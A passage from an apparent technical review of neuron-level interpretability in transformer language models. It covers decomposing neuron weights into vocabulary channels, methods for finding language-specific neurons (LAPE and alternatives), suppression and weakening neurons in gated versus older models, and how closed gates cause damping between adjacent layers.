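Shone and Dunlap also found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning in most layers, so a researcher can usually give each one a single label. This helps justify judging neurons by their output, because if the same vector had a different meaning in each later layer, one output could do many jobs.

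Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons that are each readable. Many researchers had taken this spread as a sign that the individual neurons don't mean much. The finding also means that "stores fact X" is usually the wrong description of a neuron's job. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to at least two facts, and "promotes John" describes its part in both better than either fact does.

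### Splitting one weight vector into channels

The argument that a neuron does several jobs is based on the weights and relies on a link between high kurtosis and a single meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this link on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had matched to single concepts. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than about 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. The team then asked whether a neuron with low kurtosis might be a mixture of several high-kurtosis directions.

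Their method, ROTATE, looks for these directions without running any text through the model. For a weight vector $w$, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector $h$ and use it to reflect $w$, which gives a new vector $v$ of the same length:

$$v = \left(I - \frac{2hh^\top}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right) w$$

2. Compute the token scores $z = W_U v$ and adjust $h$ by gradient descent to make this loss as small as possible:

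$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

3. Save $v$ as one "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens it affects most so that the next round can't find them again.
4. Repeat, for 50 rounds in all.

The first part of the loss rewards high kurtosis. The second penalises moving away from $w$, since otherwise the method could return any direction that affects a few tokens, even one unrelated to the neuron. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

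Avrahamy and colleagues applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. To test the input side, they had a language model describe each channel of the gate vector and write some text that fitted the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the matching text activated the neuron significantly more strongly on average. In a second test, a judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel description from five. The table compares the channels with the better of two baselines based on sparse autoencoders:

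| Test | Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text fires the neuron | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | SAE | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| | Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Judge picks the right channel | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | SAE | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

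The channels capture something real about the neurons, but more than half of Gemma's channels failed the first test, and the judge was wrong in 40–51% of cases in the second.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate vector. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 strongest examples to the channel that had the largest dot product with the input. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The design favors this result to some extent because it removes the largest contribution, but it didn't guarantee that the activation would fall nearly to zero or that the other channels would matter so little.

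For the output vector, they used a prompt in which the model repeats a series of words, and inserted the vector where the next word would go so that the model's reply would describe it. Removing a channel made that channel's top tokens 87–90% less frequent in the replies. Removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average, but results varied widely, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. The model can evidently decode several separate pieces of information from one output vector presented in isolation.

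Combining the channels also produced better descriptions of whole neurons. For 150 random Llama neurons, a judge saw a passage that fired the neuron and chose between a ROTATE description and one from another method. Overall, ROTATE won two to three times as often as the alternatives. Against the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, it won 63–69% of comparisons on moderately strong activations, ranked 100th to 500th. On the strongest activations, it nearly tied with a baseline that combined top passages with vocabulary projection. This suggests that moderate activations have causes that the strongest ones don't reveal. However, the judge saw only passages that fired the neuron, so a description could benefit from listing many possible triggers without being penalized for being too broad.

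Avrahamy and colleagues chose the number of rounds, so none of this shows that a neuron has 50 jobs. Kurtosis also tends to be higher for shorter lists of tokens, even when a longer list has one theme. For example, in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that raises ten forms of "John" equally and leaves everything else at zero has scores with a kurtosis of about 98. If it raised only five of the ten, the kurtosis would be about 198. With a large enough $\lambda$, the method would split this one obvious concept in two, finding one half first and the other after masking.

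### Many triggers, one output

The results on the input side are easy to reconcile. A gate vector may contain several channels that respond to different kinds of text, and any that matches can help open the gate. Because the neuron still has only one output vector, it can fire for several unrelated reasons and write one thing, as the "John" neuron does.

The output side is harder because a neuron promotes all its output channels whenever it fires, as Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an output vector is 0.9 times a "John" direction plus 0.4 times an unrelated "boat" direction. An activation of 5 adds 4.5 of "John" and 2 of "boat", and an activation of 10 adds 9 and 4, so the proportions stay the same. If most neurons mixed unrelated concepts in comparable amounts, nearly every strong firing would contribute two at once, and Shone and Dunlap would have found a rate close to 100%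 instead of 1%. Different models can't explain the gap, since both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A neuron's output channels may be related, as the forms of "John" were in the example. One channel may also be much larger than the rest, so a researcher who counts only large contributions would find one concept. Or the context may determine which parts of the vector have an effect. If the model is already confident that the next word is a name, adding a small "boat" component probably won't change the prediction, though the model might still mention "boat" when given the vector by itself.

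The first two explanations probably account for most of the difference, given how kurtosis and masking work. To check, researchers could run ROTATE on the neurons that Shone and Dunlap sampled and ask blinded raters whether channels from one neuron are more closely related than channels from different neurons. They could also remove one output channel at a time and measure the effect on predictions in ordinary text. Concepts that don't correspond to any token would still be a problem, because the J-lens and ROTATE both read vectors through the vocabulary.

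Turner and colleagues state the strongest form of the opposing view, that each neuron activation contributes to several features of the computation in ways that depend on the context. They give this as background to a study of a one-layer model. The view could be true of small contributions even in Llama, while the largest contribution is usually a single concept.

For some purposes, such as detection, the number of things that trigger a neuron matters more than the number of outputs it promotes. An alarm for hacking tools that relied on the "John" neuron would also go off on text about Bible study. But someone who wanted to make the model say "John" could use the same neuron regardless of what normally triggers it.

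## Finding language-specific neurons

Language is a convenient property to look for in neurons because researchers can label millions of tokens by language without judgement calls, whereas raters can disagree about whether a neuron's triggers are one concept or two. Researchers can then switch off the neurons that seem specific to one language and check whether the model gets worse at that language but not at others. A neuron counts as language-specific if it is active far more often on text in one language, or a few, than on text in the rest. In gated models, though, the standard way of finding these neurons uses the gate value and ignores the up value.

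### Scoring a neuron by its entropy

The standard method comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They call it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

1. Run the model on text in each language separately. They used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. For each neuron, compute $p_k$, the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron is active.
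3. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the result, which is low if one language has most of the total:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each one to every language in which $p_k$ is above a threshold. Neurons that never reach the threshold drop out.

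Take a neuron A that is active on 60% of German tokens and on 5% of French and Chinese ones. The three shares add up to 0.70, and dividing by 0.70 gives 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07. The entropy is about 0.51. With three languages it can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. The table compares A with three other invented neurons:

| Neuron | German | French | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
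| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.51 |

Neuron D has the same entropy as A even though it is almost never active, so the method needs a threshold on activation probability. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in Llama-2-70B. A neuron must therefore be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, gives a threshold of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B and warns that the method depends heavily on such settings.

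LAPE could also select neuron C if its entropy were low compared with other neurons'. It would then classify the neuron as specific to both German and French, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out.

### What counts as active

In a gated model, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active if its Swish output is above zero, which happens exactly when the gate value is above zero. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) uses the same definition for Llama 3. The rule therefore measures different things in different models:

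| Models | Activation function | "Active" means | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ReLU | The neuron fired | How strongly it fired |
| BLOOM, Phi-2 | GELU | The output is positive | Its strength, and weak negative outputs |
| Llama-2, Mistral | SwiGLU | The gate is open | The up value, and so the sign and size of the output |

Suppose a neuron's gate opens on half of the tokens in every language, but its up value is positive in German and negative in French. The neuron then adds its output vector in German and subtracts it in French, so its effect is highly language-specific. LAPE would still give it the highest possible entropy because it ignores the sign of the up value. It therefore groups the four combinations of gate and up signs into two pairs, although Gerstner and Schütze found that the four can function quite differently.

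*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LAPE works much worse when it tests the sign of the product instead of the gate. The experiments replace the selected neurons' gate outputs with their averages on other languages, then divide the rise in loss on the target language by the rise on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 22.8 when LAPE used the gate to select neurons, but only 4.5 when it used the product.

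The paper argues that the entropy can't separate languages because the product is positive on about half of the tokens in each one. It reports averages within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer. But an average over thousands of neurons should be near 50% even if individual neurons are far from it, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. For every neuron that is mostly positive on German, there should be about one that is mostly negative.

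Closed gates probably explain more, because they still let through a tiny output whose sign depends on the up value. A neuron that does almost nothing in French could therefore count as active on half of all French tokens. A cut-off on the size of the product of the gate and up values would avoid both this and the problem with the sign convention. The gate rule is a usable approximation of whether a neuron is on, but it doesn't show how the neuron then changes the residual stream.

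### Switching off one language

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2 at three sizes and with BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training data were much more balanced across languages. They looked at English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, but left Japanese out for BLOOM. In Llama-2-70B they selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons as language-specific. English had 836, while every other language had between 4,980 and 6,154. The researchers suspect that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own.

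They then set the activations of one language's neurons to zero, gave Llama-2-70B a set of general questions, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10:

| Language of the question | No change | Random neurons off | That language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
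| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

Switching off random neurons had little effect, so the selected ones do matter for their languages. But they are less language-specific than their name suggests. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons did. About a quarter of the neurons selected for Chinese and Japanese are the same.

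With the model's Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, its answer to a question about climbing Everest mixed Traditional characters with English. The model could still write Chinese, so those neurons can't have held all of its information about the language.

Llama-2-70B often answers in the wrong language, usually English. Raising a language's neurons to their average activation for that language increased the share of answers in the correct language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. Quality ratings rose slightly for every language except Vietnamese.

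In OPT, BLOOM, Phi-2 and Mistral, Tang and colleagues also found that removing a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that language. Selective neurons therefore occur with ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU, and there is no evidence here that gating is needed to produce them or prevents them. The method can't show that they are equally readable in the three designs, because in SwiGLU it tests only the gate.

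The distribution of language-specific neurons across layers differs between models. In Llama-2-70B, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has over 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate each language into a shared representation and the last layers translate back. In support, they found that the model's representations of the same sentence in different languages become more alike through the early layers and less alike towards the end. But BLOOM has very few language-specific neurons in its early layers. The first 20 of its 30 layers have 74 in total, while the last layer alone has 1,837, counting a neuron once for each of its languages.

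### Ranking neurons without a cut-off at zero

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron's output identifies a text's language, a method that doesn't depend on the neuron being "active". They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. They used this average as a score for guessing whether the text was in a particular language, such as German. A neuron that gives every German text a higher score than every other text has an average precision of 1. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose output drops on German texts.

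Their definition of a neuron is also broader. They count 1,359,872 in Llama-2-7B, where Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger number matches a count of every linear layer's outputs: 11,008 gate values, 11,008 up values and five vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. So a gated neuron's gate and up values count as two neurons, and many of the others aren't in the MLP's hidden vector.

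Most of the selected neurons were in the first and last few layers, both in Llama-2 and in BLOOM and XGLM, two older designs without gating. This disagrees with what Tang and colleagues found for BLOOM, perhaps because of the broader definition. In the smallest XGLM, any two languages shared less than 5% of their neurons. French and Chinese shared the most, 93 of 2,000, while French and Spanish shared 57. If these neurons reflected how languages are related, one would expect French to share more with Spanish than with Chinese.

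Kojima and colleagues fixed the neurons at their median value for the target language and let each model write freely 100 times. The table gives the share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | Before | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9% | 80% | 39% | 88% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12% | 55% | 60% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15% | 15% | 21% | 36% |

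The bottom neurons matter a lot. In BLOOM, fixing the bottom 1,000 neurons for Chinese produced Chinese text 89% of the time, compared with 1% for the top 1,000. A method that selects only neurons that become more active on a language would have missed most of this effect.

Llama-2 looks much harder to steer, but this may be due to its training data, which were about 90% English, rather than its gated layers. It also did better when it had something to translate. When a prompt asked for an English sentence to be translated "into a target language", without naming one, Llama-2-7B produced German 66% of the time with its German neurons held at fixed values, and never without this intervention. The translations were reasonable, whereas the other two models often wrote in the right language without translating anything.

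When the prompt did name a language, fixing the neurons usually didn't override it. With a request for Japanese, fixing the German, Spanish or French neurons changed almost nothing, but fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. The neurons seem to determine the output language mainly when the context doesn't indicate which one to use.

### Newer gated models

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo. The early group of neurons was mostly absent. In Llama-3.1-8B, language-specific neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28. Both generations of Llama use SwiGLU, so gating can't explain the change, but vocabulary size might. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2, so its tokeniser splits fewer words that the early layers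 must then put back together. BLOOM, which also lacks the early group, has a vocabulary of about 250,000.

Related languages share most of their neurons. Swedish and Danish have 290 in common, more than two thirds of each language's set, so a typical "Swedish neuron" would be better described as Scandinavian. Languages with their own scripts have more neurons and share few of them with languages written in the Latin alphabet. At the 1% cut-off, Tibetan has 1,492, Hindi 781 and English 61.

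To test whether these neurons can control the output language, Gurgurov and colleagues asked the model six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to make it answer in another. They set the activations of the question language's neurons to zero or slightly below, and added the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. This worked 42% of the time with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%. Replacing activations with fixed values, as the earlier studies did, worked at most 43% of the time. Switching was easier with well-represented languages.

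Choosing a model's output language does not necessarily improve its performance in that language. Mondal and colleagues reported in 2025 that replacing the activations of language-specific neurons, or fine-tuning those neurons, brought little improvement on inference and question answering in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. Gurgurov and colleagues report modest gains or no effect for most language pairs. They attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' results to using a wider range of languages, adding activations instead of replacing them, and not fine-tuning.

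Some of the gains are hard to explain by language-specific knowledge, however. Hindi and Urdu improved when the neurons of almost any language were turned up, and some Romance and Germanic languages improved with the Chinese and Tibetan neurons. This looks more like a general effect of turning up many neurons, though the languages' sets of neurons do overlap. The negative result from Mondal and colleagues seems a safer guide for anyone hoping to use this method to improve a model in a language it handles poorly.

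### Neurons that are quiet in English

All the LAPE studies find strangely few English neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's 61 raises the loss on English by just 0.004. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* offers an explanation. Its method still uses the gate output, but compares the whole range of values across languages, including the negative ones:

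1. Make a histogram of the neuron's gate output in each language.
2. For every pair of languages, measure how much the two histograms overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical).
3. Split the languages into two groups so that the overlap between the groups is as small as possible.
4. If it is small enough, assign the neuron to the smaller group.

This finds 188 neurons for English alone. Replacing their gate outputs with the average for other languages raises the loss on English by 1.47, while setting the outputs to zero raises it by only 0.01. Zeroing has little effect because the outputs are already close to zero on English text, with a mean of 0.05, compared with 0.69 in the other six languages.

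The paper calls neurons with a negative average on English "English neurons", but "not English" seems a better description, since on average their gates are nearly closed in English and open in other languages. The steering results fit this reading. Steering with these neurons switched the model from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. LAPE would miss a neuron like this because it selects for low entropy. If the neuron's gate opened on 20% of English tokens and 80% of tokens in six other languages, its entropy would be close to the maximum.

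Moving random neurons in the same layers equally far from their usual values raised the loss only about 1% as much on average, and by the same amount in every group of languages, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage. However, the method's advantage over LAPE depends on the type of intervention. When neurons' values were replaced with averages, the method's neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as LAPE's. When the values were set to zero, LAPE's Japanese neurons did about twice as much total damage as the method's.

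That last result is partly because the new method puts neurons shared by several languages in a separate category. This category contains 93% of the neurons it finds for Chinese. Most of these are shared with Japanese, and only 27 neurons respond to Chinese alone.

### What the neurons are selective for

A low LAPE score shows that a neuron's activity is uneven across languages, but not which tokens activate it within a language. Suppose two neurons have gates that each open on 60% of German tokens. One opens on ordinary German prose of every kind, while the other opens on nouns (20% of tokens), verb endings (20%) and numbers (20%). If their activation rates also match in every other language, the two neurons get identical scores, although most people would call only the first one monosemantic.

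The threshold also excludes some of the clearest cases. Arora and colleagues list a neuron whose automated description is the Italian word "più", meaning "more". It is hard to think of anything more Italian, but "più" is far too rare to keep a gate open on half of all Italian tokens. (Another neuron on their list responds to German "kalter" and Spanish "fria", both meaning "cold", so it has a clear meaning and no single language.)

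Even the neurons that LAPE selects may be specific to a script rather than a language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran LAPE on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with the same sentences written in two scripts. If a neuron represents Hindi, it should also respond to Hindi in Latin letters. They compared the neurons selected for each script by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 400 neurons that share 150 would score 0.23.

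For languages outside the Latin alphabet, the similarity was typically below 0.3. The neurons for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with the English ones. Removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced another mostly separate set. The split persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which understand romanised text better than the smaller models. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the set of neurons much less, with similarities often above 0.7 for languages such as Chinese, Thai and Korean. So these neurons respond largely to characters and common word pieces, and only a little to grammar. This fits the Everest answer, where the model lost Simplified characters but kept the Traditional ones.

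Verma and colleagues did find some neurons that survived such changes, and text generation was most sensitive to these. They are the best candidates for neurons that represent a language itself.

Language-specific neurons can also be tied to topic. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar entropy method to look for culture-specific neurons in four models. On average, 56.7% of them were separate from the language-specific neurons, and the other 43.3% were in both groups. Calling a neuron in both groups a Danish-language neuron, for example, would leave out its connection with Danish culture.

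A neuron with one clear trigger can also have many effects, depending on which later neurons use its output. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron that responds to German text in a model without gating. Later neurons detect the beginnings of common German letter and word sequences and promote the right continuation, but only if the German neuron is active.

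In a gated neuron, the gate can detect German while the up value measures something else. The distribution-aware experiments offer a hint of this. For the median neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate output varies about four times as much between languages as the average product of gate output and up value, which is what would happen if positive and negative products cancelled within each language. But that figure covers all neurons, and most of them aren't language-specific.

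The evidence so far supports calling these neurons statistically selective, but not monosemantic. They could still be readable, because "promotes verb endings in German" is a good description. To find out, researchers could take the German neurons that LAPE selects, keep only German passages, and describe each neuron's two poles separately. If most of the poles had no theme beyond being German, the label "German" would cover what makes these neurons fire; otherwise, it would only describe when their gates open.

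## Finding neurons that suppress tokens or weaken what they detect

Researchers find language-specific neurons by looking at the text that activates them. They find suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a specific set of tokens, by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vocabulary. They find weakening neurons, which write against the direction they read, by comparing each neuron's output vector with its own up vector (or with its only input vector, in GPT-2 or OPT). People often confuse suppression neurons with weakening neurons, partly because some neurons are both.

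The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B is both a suppression neuron and a weakening neuron, because it usually lowers "again" and writes against what its up vector reads. The "review" neuron is neither. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate their orthogonal output class with a suppression neuron that isn't a weakening neuron, since it lowers certain tokens without reading anything similar. Weakening neurons that don't suppress tokens are much more common. OLMo-7B has 13,330 weakening neurons, but fewer than 3,000 neurons of any kind have one of the output roles defined for GPT-2.

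### Promotion or suppression

In GPT-2, high kurtosis and negative skew in a neuron's effects across tokens identify it as a suppression neuron. In a gated neuron, the signs of the up and output vectors are arbitrary, and flipping both turns negative skew positive. Kurtosis stays the same, so you can tell from the output vector alone whether the neuron strongly affects a few tokens, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

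The GPT-2 rule would therefore label the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a suppression neuron, although it promotes "John". The rule makes the opposite mistake for the "again" neuron.

"Weakening" doesn't have this problem, because the reversal doesn't change the cosine between the up and output vectors. However, a weakening neuron subtracts what its up vector detects only when the gate is open. When the gate is closed, it adds a little of it instead.

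To find out whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses a set of tokens, a researcher can check its behavior on real text:

1. Run the model on varied text and record the neuron's gate value, up value and activation at each token.
2. Find how often each sign combination occurs and how large the activations are. Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope shows both, with examples.
3. Multiply the activations by the neuron's vocabulary projection to get the direct change in each token's score.
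4. Ablate the neuron and compare the tokens' probabilities with and without it, especially where one of them is a plausible next token.

The size of the activations matters as well as their sign. Suppose a neuron's output vector promotes "again", and its activation is 0.02 on 90% of tokens and −3 on the other 10%. The neuron usually promotes "again" slightly, but its average activation is about −0.28, so it mainly suppresses the word. The fourth step is necessary because a token's probability depends on the scores of all tokens. A neuron that lowers the score of "again" by 1 still makes the word more likely if it lowers the scores of all the alternatives by 2.

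### GPT-2's roles in a gated model

Gerstner and Schütze looked for GPT-2's output roles in OLMo-7B and found that only 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons (0.8%) fit any of them. Most of these are in the final layers. Prediction and suppression neurons are also most common in the later part of GPT-2, so the roles carry over to some extent, but only to a small fraction of the gated model's neurons.

The other 99.2% may still have readable functions, since the main roles cover only neurons with a distinctive direct effect on the vocabulary. Without a check on real text, it would be safer to merge "prediction" and "suppression" into one group of neurons that strongly affect a few tokens.

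### Weakening neurons in different layers

In OLMo-7B, strengthening neurons (the two enrichment classes) outnumber weakening ones by about nine to one. In all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, weakening neurons become common only towards the last layers. They connect this with a theory that language models work in stages, in which early and middle layers build up information about the words in the text and the last layers remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token.

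Gurnee and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 and Pythia neurons that fire very often tend to have nearly opposite input and output vectors, but they didn't explain why. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the same cosine in the early and middle layers, roughly from one eighth to five eighths of the way through each network. The median was −0.10 in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and −0.36 in Pythia-160m. At least half of these neurons would therefore miss Gerstner and Schütze's cut-off of −0.5, but the typical neuron still leans towards weakening what it detects, whereas gated neurons in the same layers lean towards strengthening it.

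The evidence from OPT is less direct. Voita and colleagues found that most token detectors in the first half of the network suppress the tokens that activate them. This is a weakening effect, but they measured it through the vocabulary rather than by comparing weight vectors. Token detectors are also a tiny share of OPT's neurons, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

This is one of the clearest differences between gated and older models, since it shows up in thousands of neurons and measuring it doesn't require judging what a neuron means. But the models also differ in age, size, training data and other design choices. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a token's identity in the stream tends to promote repeating that token, which could be why early layers remove it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses separate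 matrices and has the most negative median of the three. Old training data can't be the whole explanation either. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) found that 83.2% of neurons write against what they read in GELU models newly trained on educational web text.

### What closed gates do

The two kinds of model may do much the same thing with opposite weights. If a ReLU neuron's input and output vectors point the same way, then strengthening the direction it detects makes it add either more of that direction or the same amount as before. A ReLU neuron can therefore weaken a direction it detects only if its output vector points against its input vector. This is nearly true of GELU neurons as well.

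A strengthening neuron in a gated model can weaken the direction it reads when its gate is closed. For example, with a gate value of −1, the Swish output is about −0.27. If the up value rises from 2 to 3, the activation falls from −0.54 to −0.81, and the neuron subtracts more of that direction. The effect is small for one neuron, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62–83% of gates are closed at a typical token. They also count 53–91% of middle-layer neurons as strengthening, but their rule uses only the sign of the alignment, so random weights would give about 50%, close to the low end of that range.

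They came to this while studying why neighboring layers partly undo each other's work. Patrawala and colleagues had reported in 2025 that, in five of seven model families, the updates from adjacent layers have an average cosine of about −0.2. They proposed that each layer suggests features and the next one rejects the inappropriate ones. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan took the previous layer's update *v* out of the next MLP's input and measured how the MLP's output changed along *v*:

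$$\text{damping} = \frac{\hat{v} \cdot \big(m(x - v) - m(x)\big)}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $m(x)$ is the MLP's output for the input *x*, and $\hat{v}$ is *v* scaled to length 1. Suppose *v* has length 10. If the MLP writes 1 along $\hat{v}$ when *v* is missing and −2 when it is present, the damping is 0.3. Adjacent layers cancel when the damping is larger than what the next layer's attention and MLP write along *v* anyway.

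The damping can be split exactly among four groups of neurons. In ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, the contributions were:

| Neurons | Gate | Effect on the direction read | Contribution to damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Open | Adds to it | −0.069 to −0.012 |
| Strengthening | Closed | Subtracts a little | 71–140% of the total |
| Weakening | Open | Subtracts from it | 0.015 to 0.115 |
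| Weakening | Closed | Adds a little | Within 0.013 of zero |

The closed strengthening neurons can account for more than 100% of the damping because the open ones counteract it. In Pythia-160m and the two GPT-2 models, which have no gates, the damping comes from active neurons with opposed input and output vectors. OPT-1.3B, another older model, shows no such damping, so its token detectors are evidently too few to affect the average.

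The damping isn't selective either. In all ten gated models, the next MLP damped the previous layer's update slightly less than it damped the same layer's update from a different token. On average, it reduces a direction by 15–46% of its size, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions. A layer that writes against a feature therefore isn't necessarily suppressing that feature in particular.

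Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested the explanation by changing the activation function. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of Swish to zero. The damping fell from 0.336 to −0.002, and the cosine between adjacent updates rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In a control model trained on the same text with Swish unchanged, the cosine ended at −0.170. The result held for three orderings of the training data, and one run with Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result. The altered model had a higher loss, 2.888 compared with 2.723.

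This is strong evidence that closed gates cause the damping in these two models, but models may not need them. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained 51-million-parameter models from scratch, removing the negative part left 32% of the damping and had no detectable effect on the loss. The remaining damping came from weakening neurons, as in GPT-2. Weakening neurons also produced the damping in OLMo-1B early in its training, before closed strengthening neurons came to produce most of it.

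The closed-gate effect may also apply in reverse at the end of the network. If the last layers contain more weakening neurons, those neurons should amplify what they read when their gates are closed. Oh and colleagues measured how OLMo-1B's neurons respond to small changes in their actual input, which takes the gates into account. The neurons with the strongest link between reading and writing weaken what they read in most layers but amplify it in the last one. So gated and older models do differ in their weights, but they differ much less in how their layers change the residual stream.

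### Weakening neurons with closed gates

Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze returned to these neurons in September 2026 with *Weakening neurons*, describing them in the subtitle as having "outsize influence". They replaced the earlier terms "enrichment" and "depletion" with "strengthening" and "weakening". According to Oh and colleagues, Gerstner and colleagues compare a neuron's cosine with those of mismatched pairs, which combine one neuron's reading vector with another's output vector. This baseline shows how much alignment to expect if the pairing didn't matter.

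According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper's main result on gates is that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. This is surprising, because a neuron with a negative gate value passes on at most 28% of its up value, with the sign reversed. The effect would have to come from large up values, from many small contributions, or from neurons so close to the output that small changes matter. It would also mean these neurons are influential partly when they do the opposite of what their name suggests, as the "again" neuron does when its gate and up values are both negative.

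Closed weakening neurons contributed almost nothing in the four-way split. This doesn't contradict the newer finding, because the split measures how an MLP responds to the previous layer's update rather than an effect on the model's predictions. The split also stops five eighths of the way through the network, and most weakening neurons come after that point.

Closed gates are harder to test by switching them off. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set every closed-gate output to zero in the ten pretrained models, and all ten broke, with losses between 3.9 and 13.3. Removing a similar amount of open-gate activity also broke them. Closed gates clearly aren't negligible, although analysts who treat Swish as ReLU assume they are. But this experiment can't establish that closed gates matter more than open ones, or that the weakening neurons are responsible for the damage.

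### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A token can also become less likely because the model has become less confident in general. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving all the scores changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but someone who looked only at the first token would think a neuron had suppressed it.

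Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the entropy neurons that do this through the final normalisation. They found these neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. If the stream has length 10, adding a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it doubles the length to 20, and the normalisation then halves the part that determines the scores.

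To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the normalisation's scaling factor fixed. If the first change is *T* and the second is *F*, then 1 − *F*/*T* is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on the scaling. For random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two changes were about the same. For the strongest entropy neurons, the share was roughly as follows:

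| Model | Activation function | Share through the final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GELU | 80% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | SwiGLU | 80% |
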